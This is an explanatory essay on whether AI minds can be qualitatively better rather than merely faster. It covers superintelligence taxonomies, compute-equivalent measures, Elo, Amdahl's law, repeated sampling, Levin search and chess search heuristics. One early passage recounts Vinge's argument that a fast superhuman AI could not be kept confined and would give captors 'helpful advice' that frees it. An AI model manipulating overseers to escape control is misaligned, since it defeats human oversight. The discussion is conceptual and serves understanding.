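# Better judgement or more computing power: whether an AI can be qualitatively smarter

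## Four ways one mind can outdo another

Suppose two chess programs run on identical computers, and each has one minute to choose a move in the same position. One picks a move that wins, and the other picks a move that only draws. Since they had the same hardware and the same amount of time, the difference must lie in how they used them. The winning program may have dropped hopeless lines early, or estimated more accurately which positions were good.

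It is unclear whether this advantage is a separate source of ability or comes from computing power used earlier, to write or train the better program. The answer affects how far an artificial intelligence could surpass people. We can fairly easily imagine a machine that thinks like a person but a thousand times faster, but it is much harder to describe one that thinks better than any person, and not just faster.

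One mind can outdo another in serial speed, memory, parallelism or quality. Serial speed is how many steps a system takes one after another in a given time. Memory is how much information it can store and reach while it works. Parallelism means doing many steps, or running many copies of the system, at the same time. Quality is how much the system achieves with a given amount of speed, memory and parallelism. Compute is the number of elementary operations a computer performs. A machine can reach the same total by running faster, running longer, or doing more at once.

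Serial speed, memory and parallelism are raw resources. Anyone with money can buy more of them without having any new ideas about the problem. They are measured in steps per second, bytes and processors, which mean the same thing whatever the task, so we can understand "ten times as many processors" without knowing how the extra processors will affect the result. But "ten times the quality" has no clear meaning until someone says how to measure quality.

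### Dogs at high speed

The distinction between faster and better minds predates current AI. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge drew it in a paper for a NASA symposium, while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being held prisoner by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what. Instead of defining it, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a single human insight in a thousand years of "doggy living". He plainly expected the answer to be no. The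 obstacle he described was the dog's wiring, since he added in brackets that a dog mind that was first cleverly rewired and then run at high speed might be different.

Four years later, in *Genius dogs*, posted to an internet mailing list, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it were sped up enough, and whether a dog brain would. His answer was half joking. A person with enough scrap paper and patience can carry out the steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by simple rules, and so can in principle compute whatever a superintelligence computes. Bostrom proposed that dogs could do this too. Twenty poodles would be trained to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, and their brains would then run as software on an enormous computer. A majority vote would correct the mistakes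 of any poodle that grew bored. By following instructions on a tape, the system would execute a "universal intelligence algorithm" or simulate the brain of a human genius, and so produce feats of genius.

Hal Finney, another member of the list, objected in *Re: Genius dogs* (Finney, 1997) that the recipe assumes a superintelligent program already exists, when the interesting problem is how hard it would be to create one. He added that the dogs would only be running the superintelligence, not be superintelligent themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on AI risk, made the second point more bluntly in a reply under the same title (Yudkowsky, 1997). He wrote that the program is either intelligent or not, regardless of whether a human, a dog or a computer carries out the operations. He thought speed alone suffices if intelligence is defined as operations per second,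 but not if it means smartness.

Finney and Yudkowsky seem right about the poodles. The dogs supply speed and parallelism, and all the quality comes from the program on the tape. Their objection doesn't rule out Bostrom's guess that this program could be short enough for a person to memorise, perhaps a few facts about the layout of a neural network plus a simple learning rule. If so, most of what makes the finished mind good would come from the computing power used to run the learning rule for a long time.

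Finney also asked whether a person who thinks a million times faster, but has only their own native reasoning powers and no borrowed program, would be a superintelligence. He had argued in an earlier debate in June 1996 that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long or hard they thought. As a test, he proposed giving an average person hard problems from the Mensa intelligence tests and unlimited time. Neither he nor the other two had any results to report.

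By the following summer Bostrom had adopted Vinge's distinction under slightly different names. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, described weak superintelligence as a human-like brain at an accelerated clock speed, and strong superintelligence as an intellect that is also qualitatively superior. He now wrote that no amount of speed would make a dog brain equivalent to a human one. He was less sure about the step above humans, attributing to "some people" the view that there could be a strong superintelligence that no human brain could match at any speed. He also warned that the distinction might not be clear-cut.

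Vinge, too, became less sure that a strongly superhuman mind would be beyond human understanding. Replying to commentators on his essay, he suggested that such a creature might be a lot like a human with extraordinarily good "intuition". The part of it that makes decisions need not be much deeper than a person. Below that level, a far more complicated organisation would sift vast amounts of information and pass up what mattered. This picture is more useful than the dog example because it identifies something a better mind would do better, which is choosing what deserves attention. It also shows how hard it is to separate quality from computing power. Sifting that much information presumably takes a great deal of memory and parallel hardware, so some of the creature's good intuition would come from raw resources.

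### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom replaced the weak and strong kinds with three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human intellect can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Bostrom supported the idea of quality by comparing humans with other animals, and ordinary people with people who lack a particular mental ability.

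Bostrom changed his mind about the collective form. His early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but he did not count them as intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The book includes collectives if they improve enormously on the ones that exist today, either by adding members or by organising them better. Adding members is parallelism, a gain in raw resources, but better organisation lets the same members achieve more, so it counts as quality under the definitions given above.

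Bostrom distinguished a system's "direct reach", the tasks it can do itself as it stands, from its "indirect reach", which also includes whatever it could do after building or becoming something more capable. The three forms differ in direct reach. A very fast mind suits a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, while a large collective suits a thousand independent experiments. Bostrom argued that their indirect reach is the same, because each form could in time develop the others. For example, a fast enough mind could spend its extra time inventing a better mind.

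If that is right, quality matters less in the very long run than it first appears. But equal indirect reach holds only for systems already good enough to design a better mind. A sped-up human might do so, but Vinge's sped-up dog presumably would not. Even for systems that can, the argument leaves open how long that would take.

The book's definition can also be criticised as circular. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, paraphrases it in the entry *Quality superintelligence* as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind "but qualitatively much more intelligent". A reader who did not know what makes a mind qualitatively better learns only that it is more intelligent in a qualitative way. One reader of the book suggested substituting the ability to solve problems of vastly higher complexity. That is some improvement, but enough extra speed also lets a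 system solve more complex problems, so the substitute does not separate quality from speed.

### Measuring quality

One way out of the circle is to compare what two systems achieve instead of describing the better mind. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed measuring how small a target a system can hit, meaning the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it brought about. If that fraction is one in a million, the system has exerted about 20 bits of optimisation, because 2 to the power of 20 is roughly a million. This figure is then divided by the resources the system used. Yudkowsky was responding to a senior AI researcher who had suggested quantifying a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He objected that this counted the resources a system uses as if they were its results.

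Some older definitions of intelligence already took resources into account. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky quoted several from a catalogue that the AI researcher Shane Legg had compiled. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability "to optimally use limited resources—including time—to achieve goals". Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, without accounting for the resources used. A commenter under *Optimization* pointed out that if resources don't count, the best method is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and needs no judgement.

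Dividing performance by resources is too crude, though. A program that plays slightly better with twice the time would score about half as much, and it is unclear how to add a gigabyte of memory to an hour of processing. A cleaner method is to run both systems on the same machine, with the same memory and time, and compare the results, as was done with the chess programs at the start of this section. This is the more direct of two measures of quality, but the result depends on the resources allowed, since a program that is better after one second can be worse after an hour.

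The other measure is the compute equivalent, which is how many times as much compute the weaker system would need to match the stronger one. If an old program needs eight hours to play as well as a new one does with one hour on the same machine, the compute equivalent of the improvement is eight. This expresses a difference in quality as a ratio of compute, which allows comparisons between fields with different measures of performance.

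AI researchers mostly apply the idea to training, the stage in which a system learns. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) asked how far one would have had to scale up the methods of 2012 to reach the abilities of 2018, using more compute, more data, some tuning and "nothing more clever than that". They estimated that the effective compute behind the largest experiments grew 7.5 million times in those six years. Raw compute grew 300,000 times, and because the two kinds of growth multiply, better methods account for the remaining factor of 25. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses "effective training compute" in the same sense, to mean the raw compute that would give the same performance without algorithmic innovation.

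Researchers can rarely afford to scale up the weaker method until it catches up. Davidson and colleagues (2023) therefore used published results in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They looked for cases where a smaller model with an enhancement outperformed a larger model that lacked it but was otherwise as similar as possible. If the larger model took five times as much compute to train, the enhancement was worth at least a fivefold increase in training compute. This method often gives only a lower bound, because the smaller model did better than the larger one instead of matching it.

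The compute equivalent can also vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes it as a function f(C), where the new method using compute C/f(C) matches the old method using compute C. Suppose the new method needs only the square root of the number of steps the old one needs. When the old method takes 100 steps, the new one takes 10, so the compute equivalent is 10. When the old method takes 10,000 steps, the new one takes 100, so the compute equivalent is 100. As the paper points out, such an innovation can seem to grow more valuable every year merely because people compare the same two methods at larger scales.

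The weaker system may level off below the stronger one however much compute it gets, and in that case the word "qualitatively" is justified. It can also be justified in practice if the weaker system could catch up only with more compute than any machine we could build would supply. Better hardware and better methods also differ in how they improve results. Hardware that runs ten per cent faster speeds up every task by ten per cent. But when a method that guarantees an answer within 20 per cent of the best possible is replaced by one that guarantees 15 per cent, a task that demands 15 per cent may go at once from out of reach to routine.

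Both measures require specifying which compute is counted. Run-time compute is what a system uses while answering, and training compute is what its makers used beforehand. A program that wins a board game with equal run-time compute does play better, but it may have used far more compute in training.

### Elo ratings

In chess the result at equal resources has a standard unit. The Elo system, named after Arpad Elo, gives each player a number, and the difference D between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other:

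expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. For a player rated 200 points above an opponent, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over a hundred games, that player should score about 76 points through some mix of wins and draws. At 400 points the expected score is 0.91, or odds of ten to one. Because the formula uses only the difference between ratings, adding 500 to every rating would not change any expected score, and one cannot simply compare ratings from two groups of players who have never met.

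The Elo formula is a decent approximation. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, the statistician Arthur Berg checked it against about 2.1 million games between strong human players and nearly 100,000 between chess programs rated above 2,900. He found that it ignores the advantage of moving first, which is worth about 35 rating points to humans and 39 to programs. Human underdogs also do somewhat better than the formula predicts, while the weaker program in a game does worse. Berg estimates that a program rated 3,400 performs as if it had another 119 points when it moves first against one rated 3,200. Draws become more common as programs improve, and reach 84 per cent in some pairings of equals. A given improvement may therefore win fewer points among very strong programs than among weak ones.

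Elo ratings can also be used to find the compute equivalent. The weaker program gets more time until it scores 50 per cent against the stronger one on an identical machine, and the compute equivalent is the ratio of their times.

### Neural networks in brief

Many recent systems, in chess and elsewhere, are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of a text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, averaged over many pieces, so lower is better. If the model gave the piece that came next a probability of one quarter, the loss on that piece is 2 bits. In reinforcement learning,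 which usually comes later, the system tries things, and the training process adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward, such as a won game or a correct proof.

Researchers often compare finished models using a capability index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one such index, describes how item response theory, a technique for scoring exams, places each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a common scale, even when no model has taken every test. The theory's usual formula has the same S-shaped curve as Elo's, with a benchmark in place of the opponent.

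## What speed, memory and parallel copies can buy

### Speed

A processor that runs ten times faster finishes any fixed task in a tenth of the time, and nobody has to reorganise the work. This makes serial speed the most dependable of the raw resources.

How much harder a problem it lets you solve depends on how quickly the work grows with difficulty. If the work grows in proportion to the size of the problem, a thousandfold speedup handles a problem a thousand times as large. Looking ahead in chess is much less generous. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a program that tries everything needs 30 times as much work for each further move it looks ahead. A thousandfold speedup then buys about two more moves, since 30 times 30 is 900. (A standard method called alpha-beta search lowers that factor of 30 without changing the result.)

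### Memory

Memory saves a system from working out the same thing twice. In chess, different orders of moves often lead to the same position. A program that keeps a table of the positions it has already searched can look up the result the second time.

Complete endgame databases are the extreme case of this. Programmers build them by working backwards from checkmate and storing the outcome of every position with only a few pieces left. A chess program that reaches one of these positions can play it perfectly without searching. By 2018 the databases covered all positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. But each of the last few pieces multiplied the storage by more than a hundred, so a hundred times as much memory isn't quite enough to add one more piece. Building the databases also took a great deal of compute, so the memory holds the results of earlier work.

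Language models benefit from memory in a similar way. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematics from books into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In one test, the system proved 21 theorems from the same part of a book, either starting afresh on each one or with access to its earlier attempts and discoveries. Access to the earlier work cut the time from 23.6 hours to 17.3 and the amount of text processed by 18 per cent. Without it, the system had to rediscover the book's notation and the useful parts of the Lean library each time. Memory would have saved much less if the theorems had been unrelated.

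### Parallelism and the steps that must wait

Adding processors helps only with work that they can share. Suppose a fraction p of a job can be divided among N processors, while the rest has to happen one step after another. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the gain:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 95 per cent of a task can be divided among processors (p = 0.95), a thousand processors give a speedup of 1/(0.05 + 0.00095), or about 19.6. Even infinitely many would give a speedup of only 20, because the other 5 per cent of the work would still take as long as before. A single processor that was a thousand times faster would speed up the whole task a thousand times.

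The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If a thousand processors run for an hour and spend 95 per cent of it on work divided among them, they do what a single processor would need about 950 hours to do. His point applies when someone wants more work done in the same time, such as a more detailed weather forecast, but not when they want one particular answer sooner. Both formulas also ignore the time processors spend exchanging results, which can grow until adding another processor slows the job down.

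*FormaTheoria* reports that using up to ten AI provers at once on the parts of a hard theorem in group theory cut the measured time from 51.4 hours to 12.3, a 4.2-fold speedup. Together the provers processed 45.7 per cent more text than a single prover working through the parts in order. By Amdahl's formula, a speedup of that size from ten provers implies that about 85 per cent of the work could be shared. On that rough estimate, even an unlimited number of provers would have been only six or seven times as fast as one.

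Some problems may hardly divide at all. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle you can fill in many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others, so extra helpers have to wait. The paper calls a problem inherently serial if no circuit can solve it with a number of layers that grows much more slowly than the problem's size and a width that grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. A wider circuit can often make up for missing layers, but the width it needs may grow exponentially.

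Liu and colleagues give the example of Rule 110, which updates a row of cells according to eight simple rules. As far as anyone knows, the only general way to find a distant row is to compute the rows in between. The argument rests on a widely held belief in complexity theory that some problems with fast step-by-step solutions have no fast parallel ones. Liu and colleagues also point out that the argument concerns the worst case. Most instances in practice may have a parallel shortcut or a good enough approximate answer.

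The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram thinks brains rely on shortcuts. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he argues that much of the world is "irreducible", meaning that one can predict it only by working through it step by step, but that it always contains pockets where a simpler description lets a mind jump ahead. If he is right, finding a pocket is a gain in quality that can replace an enormous number of serial steps, but even good judgement can't find shortcuts outside the pockets.

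One long attempt at a problem can do far better than many short ones. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, analysed a puzzle with two separate paths, each L steps long, whose points carry random labels. The solver starts at the end of one path and must say which of two other endpoints lies on it, looking up the neighbours of one point at a time. L − 1 lookups always suffice. With (L − 2)/2 lookups or fewer, the solver is right exactly half the time, so a vote among many such short attempts is no better than guessing. The proof idealises a language model's written reasoning as a series of lookups, but in the paper's tests of actual reasoning models on the puzzle, voting was also ineffective below some minimum length of reasoning.

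On ordinary benchmarks the results are mixed:

- *The Sequential Edge* (2025) compared attempts that build on one another with independent attempts, using the same compute for both. The sequential method won in 43 of 45 combinations of model, benchmark and number of attempts.
- *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that on long tasks, voting among parallel answers helped only slightly, while the same amount of text spent on step-by-step reasoning helped a lot.
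- *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found the opposite for models that the experimenters pushed to keep thinking after they would have stopped. With a budget of 16,000 tokens (pieces of text), several independent lines of thought gave about 22 per cent more accuracy than one prolonged line.

These findings are probably compatible. Extra serial steps help when each one builds on earlier steps, but a model that continues after it has no useful steps left may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

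### Many independent attempts

Copies of a system can avoid waiting for one another if each tries the whole problem. Let p now be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
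| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

A system with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success per attempt does as well with a hundred attempts as a system with a one-in-a-million chance does with a million. Raising p from one in a million to one in a hundred therefore has the same effect as running 10,000 times as many copies. The compute equivalent of the improvement is 10,000, provided that an attempt uses the same amount of compute in both systems. Adding copies does not help if p is zero.

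Language models make this easy to test because they can produce a different answer each time. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from models that are now old. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in software projects, one model solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with a single attempt. On programming-contest problems, a small model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02 per cent with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. No model in the Pythia family, which had seen less code in training, solved any of them, even with 10,000 attempts.

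They also compared a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, giving both the same total run-time compute. The small model did better on school and competition mathematics because it could make more attempts, but the large one almost always did better on programming contests. So at equal compute, whether it is better to make more attempts or fewer, better ones depends on the task.

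Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that the formula fits individual problems, but that the average over a whole benchmark improves much more slowly than the formula suggests for a typical problem. This is because p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies between problems, and those left unsolved after many attempts are mostly the ones with the smallest p. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.0001. A hundred attempts solve practically all of the first half and 1 per cent of the second. A thousand attempts add almost nothing in the first half and solve only about 10 per cent of the second.

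Extra attempts can also help a better model more. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted curves to success rates on a programming benchmark and found that the rates rose more steeply with the number of attempts for models trained with more compute.

The effect of raising p is clearest in formal mathematics, because Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. PutnamBench is a benchmark of problems from a hard university competition. According to *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), the older DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, solved 22 of them with 32 attempts each and 47 with 1,024. The paper's own prover has only 32 billion parameters but solved 43 with 32 attempts, or 57 when it could also correct its proofs using Lean's error messages. The later *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports 48 with 32 attempts and no such corrections,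 one more than DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved with 1,024.

*Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes a system that solved 75.6 per cent of the benchmark with one attempt per problem, compared with 70.0 per cent for an earlier system allowed 1,840 attempts. Each of the newer system's attempts includes planning a proof, proving the parts and revising the plan, so counting attempts doesn't show how much less compute it used, if any.

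### Recognising the right answer

All these success rates assume that something picks out the correct attempt. Lean does this for formal proofs, but most tasks have nothing like it. When Brown and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model competition mathematics problems, the share with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 per cent after 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent after 10,000. When they chose an answer without the answer key, by majority vote or by using another model to score the attempts, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5 per cent to 41.4. They also read 105 correct solutions to easier problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90 per cent, which suggests that the correct answers weren't mostly lucky guesses.

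Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain why choosing a model's most common answer stops improving accuracy as attempts increase. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. The correct answer may win a vote among a few attempts by luck, but the wrong one will almost certainly win among thousands. In their data, a small model attempted each of 500 problems 256 times. It produced at least one correct answer for 88 per cent of the problems, but the vote selected a correct answer for only 45 per cent, a level it had reached by about 64 attempts. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found the same pattern when a trained checker, rather than a simple vote, chose the answer. Doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with a correct answer from 60 to 69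 per cent, but the accuracy of the chosen answers stayed at 38 per cent.

Different models might make better voters than copies of one model, as long as they make different mistakes. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation ρ, the voters carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement of nine different models acting as judges, whose errors had a correlation of about 0.39, which made them worth roughly two independent votes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also cites studies in which the results of multi-agent systems depended on how diverse the agents were as well as how many there were.

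An unreliable checker also limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. Some wrong programs also pass, and weaker models write more of these. If 80 per cent of a weak model's passing programs are correct, and a strong model is right 90 per cent of the time on its first try, the weak model can never catch up by trying again. When they penalised wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free compute.

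The timing of checks also matters. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a checker of finished answers may not help in choosing among unfinished ones. If a solver has an even chance of getting each of 20 steps right, a complete attempt succeeds about once in a million, so a solver whose work is checked only at the end needs about a million attempts on average. If a checker can reject each wrong step at once, the solver needs an average of two tries per step, or 40 single-step tries in all. Catching errors early makes the same solver thousands of times more efficient.

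### A patient person with paper

Bostrom's joke about the poodles rests on a serious premise, that a patient person with enough paper can carry out any program. If the person makes mistakes, they can repeat the work and compare the results, and if they run out of room in their head, they can use more paper. No thought that a machine can have would then be out of their reach, which suggests that quality, however useful, must in the end reduce to speed and memory.

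The argument assumes that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, which Bostrom accepted and the physicist Roger Penrose disputed. It also sets aside whether the universe contains enough matter to make the paper it would require. If we grant this, the argument refutes the strong claim that a better mind could compute things no slower mind ever could, but it is less clear that it shows anything about quality.

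One difficulty is the number of steps. Brown and colleagues estimate that a language model needs at least two operations per parameter for each token it writes. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a person doing one operation per second would take about 500 years per token, and half a million years for an answer of a thousand tokens. A defender of the argument can rightly reply that this is only a shortage of speed, since a person sped up a million times would finish in six months. But if another program finds the same answer in a thousandth of the steps, the person could carry out either program, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the better one. Quality was defined as what a system achieves with given resources, so a difference in quality can be real even if unlimited resources would erase it.

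The person must also have the right program, which was Finney's objection about the poodles. If they have to find it themselves, they are again limited by their judgement about where to look.

Some people would also object that executing a program isn't the same as understanding it. Wolfram notes that adults can hold only about five to seven items in working memory, which he thinks is one reason we can't run code in our heads. A person who worked through a chess program on paper would write down an excellent move without knowing why it was good. This matters little if we only want the move, since the person and the paper together produced it. It matters more on the next problem, because someone who understood the move could apply the idea to a similar position in seconds, while the person with the paper would have to start the whole calculation again. So this objection also seems to be about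 efficiency, measured over many related problems.

### Searching for the program

A defender of the argument has one good reply left, which is that a person could find the program by following a simple recipe that Leonid Levin described in 1973. The recipe works for any problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number.

The idea is to run every possible program and give the short ones more time. Programs are strings of bits, and a program of length l bits gets a share of 2^(−l) of the total. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) sets out a version for an ordinary computer:

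1. Choose a total time budget T.
2. Run each program of length l for at most T × 2^(−l) steps, starting with the shortest, and check whatever it produces.
3. If nothing passes the check, double T and start again.

Suppose some program of length l solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It gets enough time once T reaches 2^l × t, so the whole search takes about 2^l × t steps. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* explains that the check has to be fast because the search applies it to the output of every program.

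In one sense, no method can beat Levin's search by much. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* notes that the factor 2^l may be huge but doesn't grow with the size of the problem. If the best program takes a million times longer on a larger problem, so does Levin's search. The method is also short enough to memorise, so a patient person could solve any problem with checkable answers that some program can solve, without being told which program to use.

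The drawback is the factor 2^l, which is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10^30 for a 100-bit program. A computer that had performed 10^18 steps every second since the Big Bang would have done about 4 × 10^35 by now. That is enough to reach programs of at most 118 bits, or about 15 characters of text, even if they finished in a single step. Useful programs are usually much longer.

The same formula shows how much compute a good guess saves. The searcher can replace the shares 2^(−l) with any other starting estimate P of how likely each program is to work, which *The New AI* calls the searcher's "initial bias". The search then takes about t/P, where P is the estimate for the program that works. Doubling that estimate halves the search, and ten bits of correct advice about where to look reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1,024. The same trade-off applies to repeated attempts,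 where the number of tries needed is roughly 1/p.

In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), Levin returned to the gap between his method and what people do. He observed that the theory of optimal search ignores constant factors completely, and concluded that humans must have "quite efficient and quite universal guessing algorithms built-in". He didn't say what these algorithms are. Evolution may have found them through a very long search, in which case they are a kind of stored compute. A searcher can also improve its guesses as it goes. *The New AI* describes a version of Levin's method that adjusts P after each solved problem, so that programs resembling earlier successes get more time in the next search.

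## How a heuristic cuts the work of a search

A heuristic is a fallible rule or learned judgement about which possibilities to examine or how good they are. The starting estimate in Levin's search is one example. Board games make it easier to see how much work a heuristic saves, because the possible continuations form a tree whose branches we can count.

### A tree with nine endings

Suppose you can play A, B or C, and your opponent has three replies to each. A program scores each resulting position, with higher scores better for you. This score, called an evaluation, is an estimate of how good the position is, made without looking further ahead.

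| Your move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

Under the minimax rule, you assume that each side plays its best move, and you work backwards from the end. Your opponent will pick the lowest score in whichever row you choose, so A is worth 4, B is worth 2 and C is worth 1, and you play A. The 9 in row B is irrelevant because your opponent won't allow it. In a deeper tree, the program works back to the current position by taking the lowest value at your opponent's turns and the highest at yours.

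Minimax looks at all nine scores, but alpha-beta search finds the same answer from five. Row A guarantees you at least 4. The first reply to B scores 2, so B is worth at most 2, and the other two replies can't make it better than A. The first reply to C rules out C in the same way. The program can skip the other four scores without guessing, because A would be best whatever they were. In deeper trees, it tracks two numbers, the score you can already guarantee (alpha) and the score your opponent can already hold you to (beta). It stops searching a position once that position's value can no longer fall between them.

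Now suppose the program tries C first, then B, then A. C is worth 1, and every reply to B scores more than 1, so the program has to check them all. The same happens with A, so the program ends up checking all nine scores.

### Good moves first

If every position has b legal moves and the program looks d moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, plain minimax evaluates b^d final positions. Alpha-beta with the best possible ordering evaluates

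b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. For the small tree this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

The saving is so large because each half of the proof has to cover all the moves of only one player. To show that you can get at least 4, the program must consider every reply by your opponent, but only one good move of yours each time. To show that you can't get more than 4, it must consider all your moves, but only one good reply to each. One line of play belongs to both halves, which is why the formula has a −1.

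With 35 legal moves per position, a common estimate for chess, looking six moves ahead means examining 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, final positions. If the best move is always examined first, alpha-beta search needs to examine only 35^3 + 35^3 − 1 = 85,749 of them, about 21,000 times fewer. If the moves come in random order, a common approximation is 35^4.5, or about 9 million. With a bad enough order, alpha-beta may save nothing.

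Perfect ordering would require knowing the best moves already, so programs use quick guesses. They usually try captures early, along with moves that worked well in similar positions elsewhere in the tree. They also search one move deep, then two, then three, and start each search with the best move from the previous one. If each extra move of depth multiplies the work by six, all the shallower searches together add only about a fifth to the work of the last one.

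### Mistakes that cost more than time

A bad guess about which moves to search first only slows alpha-beta down. Programs also use heuristics to discard moves, evaluate positions and decide when to stop searching, and mistakes in these can change the answer.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, compared two kinds of chess program in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Type A examines every move to a fixed depth, while type B discards some moves and follows the promising ones further. Shannon estimated that a type A program looking three moves ahead for each side would face about a billion positions. Even at a millionth of a second per position, it would take more than 16 minutes to choose a move, and he expected it to play badly anyway. Strong human players examined far fewer lines of play and followed some of them much further, so he preferred type B.

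If a program keeps only five of the 35 moves in each position, looking six moves ahead involves 5^6 = 15,625 final positions, even without alpha-beta. But if it discards the right move, searching deeper among the others won't find it. Shannon warned against rejecting moves just because they look bad, since a move that leaves a piece open to capture may be strong if the opponent can't safely take it. If a selection rule keeps the right move 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a winning plan that depends on ten such choices survives with probability 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.

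In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote one of the leading chess programs of the time, switched from examining selected moves to examining all of them. Later programs compromised by searching moves that seem unpromising less deeply, then searching a move again at full depth if it turns out better than expected. This makes a wrong rejection less likely, though a program can still miss a move whose point appears only at great depth.

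Evaluation matters because chess searches usually stop long before the game ends. A simple evaluation might count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. If the evaluation scores a lost position as good, minimax will steer towards that position, even if the search itself makes no mistakes. A perfect evaluation would make deep search unnecessary, because the program could score the position after each of its 35 moves and play the move with the best score. Most leading programs now use neural networks to evaluate positions.

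Even a reasonable evaluation can be wrong if the search stops at a bad point. Suppose a search ends just after your queen has taken a pawn. By the piece count you are a pawn ahead, although your opponent is about to take the queen. Shannon therefore wanted programs to evaluate only fairly settled positions, and most now continue through any remaining captures before they count. A fixed depth causes another problem, which the chess programmer Hans Berliner called the horizon effect. A program that is about to lose a piece may play pointless delaying moves, because they push the loss beyond the depth it searches.

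### What a thousandfold faster computer buys

The effective branching factor is the number by which the work multiplies when a search goes one move deeper. If this number is B, a computer K times faster can search log K / log B moves deeper in the same time.

| Effective branching factor | Extra depth from a thousandfold speedup |
|---|---|
| 35 (every move examined) | 1.9 moves |
| 5.9 (alpha-beta, perfect ordering) | 3.9 moves |
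| 2 | 10 moves |

The figure of 5.9 is the square root of 35. Strong modern chess programs get down to roughly 2, lower than ordering alone could achieve, because they also search unlikely moves less deeply or skip them.

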